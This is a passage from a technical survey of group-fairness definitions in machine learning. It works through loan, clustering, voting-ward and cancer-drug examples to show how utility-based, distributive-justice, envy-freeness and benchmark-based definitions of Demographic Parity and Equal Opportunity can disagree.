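| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 |

Equal Opportunity left the bank's reward unchanged to two decimal places, whereas Demographic Parity reduced it slightly. Modelling the dynamics cut the gap by only 0.01 under Equal Opportunity, less than under Demographic Parity. This may be because a bank that lends to most qualified applicants refuses few of them, so refusals could worsen few of their records.

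Fixing qualification at the start closes the judge's loophole, since nothing the bank does later can change who was qualified on the first day. But it never counts people who become qualified later. Deng and colleagues' stepwise version counts anyone who is qualified at the current step, though the bank's earlier decisions can affect who is qualified by then.

### A loan in two stages

Blandin and Kash designed an example to show what Wen and colleagues' definition misses. Each applicant applies for a loan twice. Prime applicants repay the first loan with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.8. Subprime applicants repay the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, whether or not they got the first. One third of group Z=0 is prime, compared with two thirds of group Z=1.

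| Result of an application | Benefit to applicant (w) | Reward to lender (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, repaid | 2 | 3 |
| Loan, default | −1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 |

If an applicant repays with probability p, a loan earns the lender 3p on average and a refusal earns 2, so lending is at least as profitable as refusing when p is at least 2/3. Blandin and Kash use 2/3 as the cut-off for being qualified in Wen and colleagues' test, so prime applicants (p = 0.7) are qualified and subprime applicants (p = 0.6) are not.

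The lender in the example makes both loans to every prime applicant and none to subprime applicants. A prime applicant's expected benefit is 2×0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 from the first loan and 2×0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 from the second, or 2.5 in total. This total is the same in both groups, so the lender passes Wen and colleagues' test.

For the utility test, Blandin and Kash set τ=1, because an applicant's total benefit is at least 1 only if they repay at least one loan. They set ρ=−4, because the lender's total reward is at least 4 only if nobody defaults. (The cost C is minus the reward.) They then apply both thresholds to expected values. A subprime applicant is qualified if at least one of the lender's options meets both:

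| Loans to a subprime applicant | Expected benefit | Lender's expected reward | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 | No |
| First only | 0.8 | 3.8 | No |
| Second only | 1.1 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Both | 1.9 | 3.9 | No |

Subprime applicants are qualified because refusing the first loan and granting the second is good for both applicant and lender. Prime applicants are also qualified, since two loans give them a benefit of 2.5 and the lender 0.7×3 + 0.8×3 = 4.5. Under the prime-only policy, only prime applicants reach a benefit of 1. The share of qualified applicants with a good outcome is therefore 1/3 in group Z=0 and 2/3 in group Z=1 (Blandin and Kash round these to 0.34 and 0.66), so the lender fails the utility test.

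A lender who refused subprime applicants the first loan and approved all other loans would pass, since everyone's expected benefit would be at least 1. The groups' actual results would still differ. Prime applicants have a 94% chance of repaying at least one loan and subprime applicants 70%, so 78% of group Z=0 and 86% of group Z=1 would do so.

### Whether the utility verdict is better

In an earlier version of the paper, Blandin and Kash call their Equal Opportunity superior to Wen and colleagues'. Their argument for this example has four steps:

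1. Equal Opportunity should protect everyone for whom some available policy would be good for both the applicant and the lender.
2. Subprime applicants are as likely to repay the second loan as prime applicants are to repay the first, so a policy that makes them wait one period is good for both.
3. Under the prime-only policy they never get a loan, and they make up a larger share of group Z=0.
4. The policy therefore denies a good outcome to more of the qualified people in group Z=0, and a definition that ignores subprime applicants can't detect this.

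The second step is true by construction, but it depends on the chance of repayment rising after a refusal. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, a refusal makes an applicant a worse risk. If the chance of repaying the second loan were below 2/3, waiting would no longer meet either threshold, and subprime applicants wouldn't be qualified. The third step follows from the numbers and the fourth from the other three, so the disagreement is about the first step.

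A lender can pass the utility test while judging applicants on the risk they pose now. It can refuse subprime applicants the first time, when their 60% chance of repaying makes them a bad risk. It fails the test only if it refuses them the second time, when their chance is 70%, above its own cut-off. A lender who judged present risk at each application would make the second loan. A lender could argue that it is fair to consider only present risk, since it has no duty to plan for what applicants may become. In this example, that argument counts against the prime-only policy and against a definition that uses the first day's risk for both decisions.

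The prime-only policy also earns the lender less than waiting does, 4.0 rather than 4.1 from each subprime applicant. Wen and colleagues' definition permits this unfair policy, but they look for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the definition, so a lender who followed their whole procedure would wait here.

The example also doesn't show that qualification has to depend on what could have happened. Checking actual qualification again at the second application would be enough, because everyone is above 2/3 by then and the prime-only lender approves one third of group Z=0 and two thirds of group Z=1. Since Γ=1 for every applicant, utility Equal Opportunity is the same as utility Demographic Parity here.

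A small change to the example shows why the counterfactual definition is necessary. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a first loan, and a 90% chance of repaying a second if they got the first, or 60% if they didn't. Two loans give the applicant 2.5 and the lender 1.8 + 2.7 = 4.5, so Γ=1. If the lender refuses the first loan, the applicant stays at 60% and doesn't look qualified at the start or at any later step. The refusal is a self-fulfilling prophecy, like the judge's, and only the utility definition still counts the applicant as qualified.

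Here the objection from present risk is much stronger. To give this applicant a good outcome, the lender must make a loan that it expects to be less profitable than refusing, in the hope of making a better one later. The borrower may then take the second loan from a competitor. The framework can allow for this through C. If the lender expected to keep fewer than about 29% of such borrowers, its expected reward would fall below 4 and they wouldn't be qualified. A lender who expected to keep most of them could still say that fairness requires it to judge applicants accurately, not to help them become better applicants. Blandin and Kash's definition assumes that fairness requires more than accurate judgement. The two-stage example doesn't test that assumption, because its subprime applicants improve without the lender's help.

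## Choices that the general definitions leave open

Blandin and Kash wrote in the abstract of their 2021 preprint that their definitions "unambiguously extend to all machine learning environments". On a 2022 poster, *Generalizing Group Fairness via Utilities*, they claimed only that utility functions generalise better than a classifier's variables. In their 2023 article, they aimed to "unify" what existing definitions have in common and accepted that Equal Opportunity could be generalised in other ways.

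The utility definitions determine whether a policy is fair only after someone has specified all seven components and chosen between thresholds and averages. The same policy can be fair or unfair depending on these choices, and the two-stage loan example shows how easily the result changes.

### Expected benefits and actual results

With τ=1, the policy that refuses subprime applicants the first loan and approves every other application satisfies both utility Equal Opportunity and utility Demographic Parity. But prime applicants, who make up one third of group Z=0 and two thirds of group Z=1, have an expected benefit of 2.5, compared with 1.1 for subprime applicants. The average benefits are therefore

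- group Z=0: (1/3) × 2.5 + (2/3) × 1.1 = 1.57
- group Z=1: (2/3) × 2.5 + (1/3) × 1.1 = 2.03

and the policy fails the alternative version of each definition, which compares averages.

It also fails if τ applies to people's actual outcomes. Blandin and Kash justify τ=1 by saying that applicants suffer significant harm unless they get at least one loan and repay it. Under this policy, 22% of group Z=0 and 14% of group Z=1 suffer that harm. This difference doesn't count under the formal definition, which applies τ to expected values. Every subprime applicant has W=1.1 and so counts as having a good outcome, even those who default.

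The article supports both readings. In a footnote, Blandin and Kash say that people's rankings of outcomes could replace numerical utilities, since the definition depends only on the probability that a person gets an outcome that counts as good. That is true only if τ applies to actual outcomes, because expected values depend on the numbers. If a default had a benefit of −2 instead of −1, the subprime applicant's expected benefit would be 0.7×2 − 0.3×2 = 0.8, which is below τ, although the chance of repaying would still be 70%.

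The next table compares this policy with two others. Under "one loan each", prime applicants get only the first loan and subprime applicants only the second. Under "extra loans for Z=0", the lender follows the waiting policy but also gives the first loan to seven eighths of the subprime applicants in group Z=0, chosen by lottery. The lender's reward is an average over two groups of equal size.

| | Subprime applicants wait | One loan each | Extra loans for Z=0 |
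|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's expected benefit is at least 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average benefit, Z=0 and Z=1 | 1.57, 2.03 | 1.10, 1.10 | 2.03, 2.03 |
| Chance of a repaid loan, Z=0 and Z=1 | 78%, 86% | 70%, 70% | 88.5%, 86% |
| Lender's reward | 4.30 | 4.10 | 4.24 |

Only "one loan each" is fair on all three readings, but it also gives both groups their lowest average benefit and the lender its lowest reward. Every prime applicant gets one fewer loan than under the waiting policy, and no one else gets more. Blandin and Kash later criticised Wen and colleagues' equality constraint for allowing this kind of result, which violates what they call the "no-harm" principle. The objection applies equally to their own version that compares averages.

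The extra loans equalise the average benefits without hurting any applicant, but they require the lender to treat subprime applicants from different groups differently. A lender who can't do that can equalise the averages only by giving prime and subprime applicants the same expected benefit. A subprime applicant's expected benefit can't exceed 1.9, even with both loans, so each prime applicant would have to lose at least 0.6. Whether the lender may use group membership depends on which rules belong in M, the set of available decision rules.

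### Which rules count as available

M matters even more for Equal Opportunity, because a person is qualified only if some rule in M would be good for both sides. Blandin and Kash say the analyst can get M directly from the MDP, as the set of all its policies. But the analyst also chose the MDP's states, which affect what policies are possible. In the loan example, the state includes the date, so a policy can refuse an applicant the first time and approve them the second time.

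Suppose instead that the bank's software classifies each applicant once and uses the same decision for both applications. If the bank refuses a subprime applicant twice, the applicant's benefit is 0, which is below τ. If it lends twice, its expected cost is −3.9, which is above the threshold ρ=−4. Choosing between the two by lottery also fails, because any chance of lending twice raises the expected cost above −4. Subprime applicants are therefore no longer qualified, and a bank that lends only to prime applicants passes utility Equal Opportunity, which it failed when M contained policies that depend on the date.

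The applicants, their chances of repaying and the bank's decisions are the same in both cases, so the bank passes only because it bought less flexible software. Blandin and Kash designed Γ to stop decision-makers from changing who looks qualified through their decisions, but a decision-maker can still do so by limiting its options. A regulator could prevent this by defining M as the policies that a competent lender could reasonably use, not just those this lender's software supports. The regulator would then have to judge what is reasonable, because the definition doesn't specify it.

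The cost threshold has a similar effect. No policy earns the bank more than 4.1 on average from a subprime applicant, so if the bank required 4.2 instead of 4, subprime applicants would again be unqualified and prime-only lending would satisfy Equal Opportunity. At 4.6, nobody would be qualified, and there would be no one to compare. Blandin and Kash chose ρ=−4 to rule out defaults. Applying that standard to actual results would favour the subprime applicants, because a prime applicant with two loans has a 56% chance of repaying both, while a subprime applicant with only the second loan has a 70% chance of repaying it.

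### Balance as a benefit

Blandin and Kash write that they can represent balanced clustering as utility Demographic Parity by letting W be the balance of a person's cluster. However, neither requirement implies the other.

If every cluster contains only one group, the balance of every cluster is 0, so everyone has W=0. The same percentage of each group then reaches τ, whatever τ is, so this clustering satisfies Utility Demographic Parity perfectly even though it has the worst possible balance.

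The reverse can also happen. Suppose six red and six blue people are in two clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 4 |
| Blue | 1 | 5 |
| Balance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Red share of the cluster | 67% | 44% |
| Blue share of the cluster | 33% | 56% |

This clustering meets a target balance of 0.5. But if τ=0.8, only the people in cluster 2 have a good outcome. Cluster 2 contains 67% of the red group and 83% of the blue group, so the clustering doesn't satisfy utility Demographic Parity.

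The mismatch arises because a target balance sets a minimum for every cluster, while parity compares groups. A clustering meets a target t exactly when everyone has W ≥ t. Parity then holds at τ = t, because both groups score 100%, but it can fail at any higher τ. Parity at τ = t can also hold when the clustering misses the target, because if nobody reaches t, both groups score 0%.

The framework can express the stricter requirement of equal shares in every cluster by using one condition per cluster. If W is 1 for people in cluster k and 0 for everyone else, and τ=1, Utility Demographic Parity becomes P(J=k | Z=0) = P(J=k | Z=1), which must then hold for every k. Blandin and Kash express principal fairness in a similar way, with a separate condition for each of the four types of defendant. However, W defined this way no longer measures how good an outcome is for anyone. Each condition counts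 a different cluster as the good one, which makes sense only if nobody knows yet which cluster will turn out to be desirable.

For representative clustering, Blandin and Kash use a different benefit, the share of a person's cluster that belongs to the person's own group. For the twelve people above, with τ=0.5, everyone has a good outcome if W is the balance of the cluster, compared with 33% of red people and 83% of blue people if W is the own-group share.

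Switching from the threshold to averages changes the verdict again. The average own-group share is 0.52 for both red and blue people, so the clustering is perfectly fair. The equality is not a coincidence. Let R and B be the sizes of the two groups, and let S be the sum, over all clusters, of

(red members × blue members) / all members

Each red person's own-group share is 1 minus the blue share of their cluster. The average over the R red people is therefore 1 − S/R, and the same steps give 1 − S/B for the blue group. If the groups are the same size, these averages are equal for every clustering, so a test that requires equal average own-group shares rules out nothing. If the groups differ in size, the averages are equal only when S = 0, so the test accepts only complete segregation, where no cluster contains both groups.

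The choice of benefit in clustering is still an open question. *Socially fair* clustering counts only distance, and *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) criticises it for ignoring how well each group is represented within the clusters. The paper instead includes both distance and proportional representation in a group's utility. No definition of parity can settle how much further people should travel for better representation, so anyone who combines the two has to decide that themselves.

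### Claims that can't all be met

When people's outcomes depend on each other, there may be no single rule that gives every qualified person a good outcome, even if each of them could have one under some available rule. In the two-stage loan example, one policy can give all of them a good outcome because the lender has enough money for everyone.

Suppose two blue and four red voters must form two wards of three. A good outcome for a voter is to belong to the ward's majority, so W is 1 for voters in the majority and 0 for the rest. If the blue voters share a ward, they outnumber the one red voter there. If they are in different wards, red voters have the majority in both.

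| | Blue voters together | Blue voters apart | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue voters in a local majority | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Red voters in a local majority | 75% | 100% | 80% |

Every voter is in a local majority on some map. If both maps are acceptable to the planner, all six voters are qualified, so utility Equal Opportunity is the same as utility Demographic Parity. But no map puts all six in a local majority, and neither kind of map gives the groups equal rates.

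A lottery between the two kinds of map can equalise the chances. If the blue voters share a ward with probability p, the chance of a good outcome is p for a blue voter and, on average, 0.75p + (1−p) = 1 − p/4 for a red voter. These are equal only when p = 4/5, which makes both 0.8. So a fair rule exists if M includes lotteries, but not if it contains only maps. However, the lottery still produces an unequal map every time, and residents who have to live with that map for a decade might not accept it as fair just because the draw was fair.

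The threshold version gives different answers for the same lottery, because W is each voter's expected benefit. If the planner also draws lots to decide which red voter joins the blue pair, every voter has W = 0.8 when p = 4/5. With τ = 1, nobody reaches the threshold, so parity holds trivially. With τ = 0.5, everybody reaches it, so parity also holds. But everybody would still reach it with p = 1/2, when blue voters have a 50% chance of a good outcome and red voters have an 87.5% chance.

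One could instead require that a single rule satisfy all the qualified people together. This doesn't work for the six voters, because one map can satisfy at most five of them, the two blue voters and three of the four red ones, and nothing determines which red voter to leave out. Blandin and Kash's person-by-person test is easier to apply and gives sensible results in other cases. If 300 applicants would do well at a college with 100 places, it is reasonable to call all 300 qualified and to require equal admission rates among them. But being qualified then means only that a person has a claim to be considered, which the decision-maker may be unable to meet.

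### The reply that open parameters are an advantage

Blandin and Kash expect people to disagree about W and the thresholds. They call this "a feature of our framework" because it separates how a decision affects individuals from what is fair.

This is a good reply for some disputes. Whether to include turnout in the benefit of living in a Chicago ward is partly a factual question about who votes, and the framework makes the analyst confront it. In simple cases, the choice of W doesn't even matter. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives conditions under which equal expected utility reduces to a standard criterion for classifiers. For example, suppose approval is worth b₁ to every qualified person and refusal is worth b₀, whatever their group. The average benefit of a group's qualified members is then

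b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) × (their approval rate)

so if b₁ and b₀ differ, the averages are equal exactly when the approval rates are. Two analysts could disagree completely about how much a loan is worth and still agree on whether the lender satisfies Equal Opportunity.

The reply is much weaker for the choices in the loan example. Two people could agree on every number in the table of three lending policies and still disagree about whether the waiting policy is fair. One might think it enough that every applicant can expect a benefit of at least 1. The other might object that group Z=0 gets less on average, or that more of its members end up without a repaid loan. They disagree about what fairness requires, and the framework leaves that choice to them.

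The same is true of M and ρ. Setting ρ means deciding how much a lender must give up before it may turn away someone who would benefit, and setting M means deciding which alternatives the lender had a duty to consider. Both choices define the decision-maker's obligations, so they are part of deciding what is fair, even when they are treated as inputs. A bank knows its own costs and systems better than anyone else does, so it will often supply these inputs and help set the standard it is judged by.

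The framework does make these choices visible. A regulator can ask a bank to state its M and ρ, which a bare approval rate doesn't specify. The regulator can also ask for results over a range of values, as Blandin and Kash provide for Chicago by plotting results for many values of τ. For the waiting policy, utility Demographic Parity holds for any τ up to 1.1. For τ above 1.1 and up to 2.5, only prime applicants have a good outcome, so the rates are 33% and 67%. Above 2.5, no applicants do, and parity holds again. A regulator would learn far more from these results than from a pass at τ=1.

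### Later uses of the framework

Blandin and Kash seem to have done most of the later work with the framework themselves, and outside researchers have published little direct criticism of it. Their simulation in *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* shows that the choice between averages and thresholds can matter. In the simulation, a lender with limited cash considers one applicant at each of ten steps. Each applicant has a credit score of 0, 1 or 2, and scores in group Z=0 are less likely to rise after a loan is repaid. The benefit is the credit score, and the threshold is the score above which an applicant is more likely to repay than to default. The results are averages over 5,000 episodes.

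| What the lender optimises | Profit | Average score, Z=0 and Z=1 | Gap in average score | Gap in share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648, 0.745 | 0.097 | 7.7% |
| Profit, with an Equal Opportunity constraint on approvals | 0.860 | 0.531, 0.713 | 0.182 | 12.1% |
| Profit and credit scores | 0.625 | 0.883, 0.782 | 0.101 | 5.1% |
| Profit, credit scores and a small gap | 0.278 | 0.906, 0.839 | 0.067 | 8.9% |

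The constraint on approvals lowered both groups' scores and widened both gaps, which supports the case for measuring benefits instead of decisions. But which policy is fairest depends on how benefit is measured. The last policy has the smallest gap in average score, while the third has the smallest gap in the share above the threshold. The choice of measure also matters financially, because the lender's profit under the third policy is more than twice its profit under the last.

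The components are also easy to get wrong. Blandin and Kash describe the threshold measure as utility Equal Opportunity, in which applicants are qualified if their score is above the threshold. But they also define a good outcome as a score above the threshold, so every qualified applicant would have a good outcome and the criterion could never fail. Their formula compares the share of each whole group with a good outcome, which makes it a measure of utility Demographic Parity.

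A different kind of threshold would give yet another result. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) sets its threshold on the difference in utility between the groups, not on each person's benefit, and counts a difference only if the protected group is worse off. Under the third and fourth policies in the table, group Z=0 has the higher average score, so if Z=0 is the protected group, the gaps of 0.101 and 0.067 don't count.

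In their 2024 paper on multi-objective rewards, Blandin and Kash again combine the three aims of the last policy in the table, as a weighted sum of rewards. They prove that some weights guarantee that one or both groups are no worse off than under the policy that is best for the decision-maker, but the user still has to choose the weights. Another choice is how to reward a small gap. Their reward at each step is 1 plus the previous cumulative gap minus the new one, where the cumulative gap is the absolute difference between the groups' running totals of benefit. When these rewards are added up without discounting, the intermediate gaps cancel, leaving only the first and last. A program therefore loses no reward if one group is ahead for five steps and the other is ahead by the same amount for the next five.

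Another approach is to learn from experts what they consider fair. In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) observe that choosing a fairness measure for a new task is hard, and that people mostly do it by hand. Their program measures the accuracy of an expert's decisions, such as those of a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness, and their gaps in Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity. It then searches for weights on these measures that lead a newly trained classifier to behave like the expert, and can use the same weights to train a classifier for another task. In their experiments, the method recovered experts' preferences and transferred them to new datasets.

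The method uses the classifier versions of both criteria, so it doesn't learn W, τ, ρ or M. Extending it to learn these would be difficult, because the same decisions can fit very different values. A bank that lends only to prime applicants may care nothing about fairness, or it may follow utility Equal Opportunity strictly and believe it must make the same decision on both of an applicant's loans.

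## Other attempts at one general definition

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) also replaces predictions with benefits, as Blandin and Kash do. It starts from philosophical theories about how to share out benefits and harms. In its framework, equality between groups is one of several standards an analyst can choose.

### A framework based on distributive justice

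The analyst makes four choices:

- the benefit to a person for each combination of decision and true label
- the groups to compare
- a claim differentiator, meaning a feature that justifies unequal benefits
- a pattern of justice, meaning a rule for what counts as a just distribution

Let b₁₁ be the benefit of approval to someone with Y=1 and b₁₀ its benefit to someone with Y=0. For refusal, the corresponding numbers are b₀₁ and b₀₀. A person's benefit W is whichever of the four applies. Let L be the claim differentiator (J in the paper). If the pattern is equality, fairness requires

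E[W | L=l, Z=0] = E[W | L=l, Z=1]

for each value l that the analyst considers relevant.

This becomes Demographic Parity if there is no claim differentiator and the benefit of a decision doesn't depend on the true label (b₁₁=b₁₀ and b₀₁=b₀₀), provided that approval and refusal are worth different amounts and each benefit is the same for both groups. A group's average benefit then depends only on its approval rate. It becomes Equal Opportunity if L is the true label and the analyst looks only at people with Y=1. As in the previous section, b₁₁ and b₀₁ need only differ from each other and each be the same for both groups. The benefits for people with Y=0 don't matter, so an analyst can use Equal Opportunity while believing that a loan harms someone who defaults.

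Both equivalences can fail when a decision is worth more to one group than to the other. Suppose approval is worth 1 to everyone, while refusal is worth 0 in group Z=1 and −1 in group Z=0, whose members then have to use more expensive credit. A lender who approves 50% of each group satisfies Demographic Parity, but the average benefit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in group Z=0 and 0.5 in group Z=1. Raising the approval rate in group Z=0 to 75% would equalise the averages.

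The same happens with Equal Opportunity. Under Rule B in the first section's table of loan applicants, the lender approves 80% of good applicants in each group. These applicants' average benefit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in group Z=0 and 0.8 in group Z=1. To equalize the benefits, the lender would have to approve 36 of the 40 good applicants in group Z=0 instead of 32.

These answers depend on which outcome the analyst counts as zero benefit. Suppose instead that refusal is worth 0 to everyone, and approval is worth 2 in group Z=0 and 1 in group Z=1. A loan still makes twice as much difference to group Z=0. But if the lender approves 50% of group Z=1, equal average benefits now require approving only 25% of group Z=0, so the group that gains more from each loan has the lower approval rate. Baumann and colleagues allow benefits to differ by group, but leave how to measure them outside the scope of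 their paper.

### Alternatives to equality

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the choice of pattern with the example of a new cancer drug. Y=1 means that a patient wouldn't have serious side effects from the drug. They measure benefit in years of healthy life lost over the following year, which gives 0 for a treated patient without side effects, −0.8 for a treated patient with them and −0.4 for an untreated patient. On average, treatment helps patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and these are the patients the hospital treats. It treats fewer minority patients because they are more likely to have side effects.

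Suppose each group has 100 patients. Thirty patients in the minority and 70 in the majority have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects. Everyone else has a 30% chance.

| | Hospital's own rule | Equal treatment rates | Equal average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority patients treated | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Majority patients treated | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Average benefit, minority | −0.328 | −0.360 | −0.328 |
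| Average benefit, majority | −0.232 | −0.280 | −0.328 |

Demographic Parity makes both groups worse off, because the hospital gives the drug to 20 minority patients it will probably harm and withholds it from 20 majority patients it would probably help. Philosophers call this levelling down. Equalising average benefits also levels down, because the hospital would have to withhold the drug from 40 majority patients without benefiting anyone.

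Three other patterns tolerate some inequality. Maximin selects the rule that is best for the worst-off group. Here it rules out equal treatment rates but permits both the last column and the hospital's own rule, which give the minority the same average. Prioritarianism maximises the sum of the two averages, with extra weight on the worse-off group, so it selects only the hospital's own rule. Sufficientarianism requires each group's average to reach a minimum, so a group can pass even if many of its members are far below that minimum. Blandin and Kash's threshold τ differs because it applies to each person.

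Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a safeguard against levelling down. They write that the groups should have equal benefits as long as no group is "better off" than it would be without a fairness requirement. They must mean "worse off", since the condition would otherwise protect no one.

Baumann's 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, keeps the same four choices and presents them as a tool for auditors. If a company says its system is fair because it satisfies Demographic Parity, an auditor can use the framework to identify the company's assumptions about benefits and who has a claim to them.

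The framework is stated for a single yes-or-no decision, but its equation would also work for other measures of benefit. If W is the negative of a person's distance to their cluster centre, equality gives Abbasi and colleagues' counterpart of Demographic Parity in clustering, and maximin gives the objective they use. If W is the benefit over an episode and L is qualification at the start, equality gives Wen and colleagues' Equal Opportunity.

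The choice of L is harder to carry over. If L is the true label, a judge's decisions can still affect who counts as qualified. Using Blandin and Kash's Γ as the claim differentiator would prevent this and give the version of their Equal Opportunity that compares averages.

### Envy-freeness and equitability

In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah adapt two criteria from economists' work on dividing goods. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's outcome to their own, and equitable if everyone benefits equally from their own outcome. Suppose one person values only outcome A and another values only outcome B. If both get B, the division is envy-free because they have the same outcome, but it is not equitable because only the second person benefits.

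Hossain and colleagues apply equitability and envy-freeness to group averages, because applying either to individuals would force a lender to treat all applicants alike. Group equitability requires two groups to have equal average benefits. Group envy-freeness requires the members of a group to value their own outcomes, on average, at least as much as they would value the other group's outcomes. If everyone values approval at 1 and refusal at 0, group equitability is the same as Demographic Parity, and so is group envy-freeness if it holds in both directions. Applying these criteria only to people with Y=1 gives Equal Opportunity.

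Group equitability is the same as equality in Baumann and colleagues' framework when there is no claim differentiator. Envy-freeness differs because it never compares one person's benefit with another's. In the example where refusal harms group Z=0 more, approving 50% of each group leaves neither group envious. If the lender raised the approval rate for group Z=0 to 75%, group Z=1 would envy group Z=0, because the members of Z=1 would get an average benefit of 0.75 with the other group's outcomes but only 0.5 with their own. Envy-freeness therefore agrees with Demographic Parity here, though the benefits differ by group.

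The analyst chooses which sets of people to compare, and these sets don't have to depend on a true label. The comparison can also go in only one direction. For example, a lender could require that people who would repay don't envy people who would default. Hossain and colleagues note that it is unclear how to form these sets when a bank offers several types of loan, because an applicant might repay one type and default on another.

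Their method also scales each person's benefits so that the values of all possible outcomes add up to 1. An equitable solution therefore always exists. With five possible advertisements, for example, showing each person one at random gives everyone an expected benefit of 0.2. Blandin and Kash's definitions do not guarantee an equitable solution. But the guarantee comes from the scaling, which assumes that everyone's possible benefits have the same total.

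In a simulation with five advertisements and four groups, Hossain and colleagues compared programs that penalised unfairness with one that only minimised the advertiser's loss. Penalising envy reduced it by about half or more, and penalising unequal benefits reduced the inequality by about 30% or more. Both penalties increased the advertiser's loss. The researchers generated people's preferences at random, so these effects may differ in size for real audiences.

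Envy-freeness would be a poor test of a clustering, because when everyone joins their nearest centre, nobody would be closer to anyone else's. In the earlier example of four red and four blue people, putting both centres at 0 is envy-free even though only the blue people have to travel. Equitability does capture this difference in travel. Hossain and colleagues also mention the core, another economic idea, which researchers had already applied to clustering and which is the basis of proportional fairness.

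An envy test for repeated decisions would require more information than a comparison of returns. For example, a bank would have to estimate how an applicant's credit record would have changed under another person's sequence of approvals and refusals.

### Outcomes compared with what was possible

The loan example gave an approval rate of 75% or 25% for group Z=0, depending on the zero point. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, avoid this problem by comparing each person's benefit with the best or worst they could have received. They study services that are too scarce for everyone to get the one that suits them best. Each of their four criteria requires groups to have the same average on one of these measures:

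| Measure | Calculation | A group is better off if its average is |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | W − lowest possible W | Higher |
| Regret | highest possible W − W | Lower |
| Gain | W / lowest possible W | Higher |
| Shortfall | W / highest possible W | Higher |

A person's improvement and regret add up to the difference between their best and worst possible benefits. Two groups can therefore have equal improvement and equal regret only if this difference is the same on average in both. In the loan example, it is 2 for group Z=0 and 1 for group Z=1, wherever the analyst sets the zero point for benefits. If the lender approves 50% of group Z=1, equal improvement requires approving 25% of group Z=0, and equal regret requires approving 75%. Measuring benefits from a benchmark removes the arbitrary zero, but the analyst then has to choose the benchmark.

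The choice between differences and ratios also matters. Suppose the worst service would give one household a 20% chance of staying housed and another a 50% chance, and both get a service that adds 10 percentage points. Their improvement (the difference) is equal, but the gain (the ratio) is 1.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

Mashiat and colleagues found these conflicts in records of 3,375 American households that received homeless services. The services were emergency shelter, six months of rented housing, and up to two years of housing with intensive support. They defined benefit as the estimated chance that a household would not need homeless services again within two years. The best and worst services differed in this chance by 0.07 on average for households without children and by 0.04 for those with children.

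The actual allocation favoured households without children by 0.013 when measured by improvement, but favoured households with children by 0.016 when measured by regret. These gaps add up to 0.029, which matches the difference of about 0.03 in what was at stake. Both gaps are small, and the estimates for services that a household didn't receive came from a statistical model, so errors in the model could change which group appears to be favoured.

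An analyst who knows the MDP can calculate the benchmarks for reinforcement learning too. In Wen and colleagues' coin-flip example, the majority's benefit is 1/2 under every policy, so its improvement and regret are both 0. The minority's benefit can be anything from 0 to 1. Equal benefit requires giving the minority 1/2, equal regret requires 1, and equal improvement requires 0. Equal improvement is hard to defend here, since it holds the minority at its worst outcome only because no policy can help the majority.

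In clustering, Abbasi and colleagues' relative error already uses a similar benchmark, though for a whole group instead of each person.

None of the three papers applies its definition to clustering or reinforcement learning. They also differ in what they use in place of the true label:

| | In place of the true label | Still chosen by hand | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | A claim differentiator, which can be the label itself | Benefits, groups, claim differentiator, pattern of justice | One yes-or-no decision per person |
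| Hossain and colleagues | The sets of people to compare | Benefits, sets of people, envy-freeness or equitability | Assigning each person to one of several classes |
| Mashiat and colleagues | Each person's best or worst possible benefit | Benefits, groups, available services, benchmark, difference or ratio | One allocation of scarce services |

### Equal distributions of outputs

A purely statistical definition avoids the problem of measuring benefit. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, studies regression, in which the prediction Ŷ is a number such as an income. Demographic Parity then requires

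P(Ŷ in E | Z=0) = P(Ŷ in E | Z=1) for every set E of possible predictions

so the whole distribution of predictions must be the same in each group, not only the average.

A program can achieve this by making ordinary predictions first and adjusting them afterwards. Suppose it predicts incomes of 20, 30 and 40 for three people in group Z=0, and 30, 50 and 70 for three people in group Z=1. If the groups have equal weight, the adjustment with the smallest total squared change averages the predictions of people with the same rank, which gives both groups predictions of 25, 40 and 55. Fukuchi proves that, under some technical assumptions, the best fair method improves with more data as fast as the best ordinary method, unless the adjustment is harder to estimate than the predictions. Engineers can therefore concentrate on improving the ordinary predictions.

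This definition is easy to extend because it needs only an output and a group. In clustering, the output is the cluster number, so every cluster must contain the same share of each group's members. In reinforcement learning, the output can be the decision at each step, so the definition requires parity at every step. It also equalises across groups any benefit that depends only on the output.

But the equation doesn't specify whether a high number is good or bad. The adjustment lowers the highest prediction in group Z=1 from 70 to 55, which hurts that person if the number sets a credit limit and helps them if it sets an insurance premium. Equal outputs also don't guarantee equal benefits when the same output is worth more to one group. And since the definition doesn't account for who is qualified, it generalises Demographic Parity but not Equal Opportunity.

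### The case for separate definitions

Baumann and the philosopher Michele Loi argue that the right criterion depends on what a decision is for. In a study included in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, they reject Demographic Parity for private insurance premiums. They assume that insurance should protect people from bad luck, and that differences between groups' average risks don't call for compensation. An insurer that equalised premiums would make the lower-risk group subsidise the higher-risk group.

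They also reject a criterion resembling Equal Opportunity, that people with equal claims should pay equal premiums, because whether someone makes a claim in a particular year is largely due to chance. Instead, they recommend sufficiency, which requires each group to have the same average claims among people who pay the same premium.

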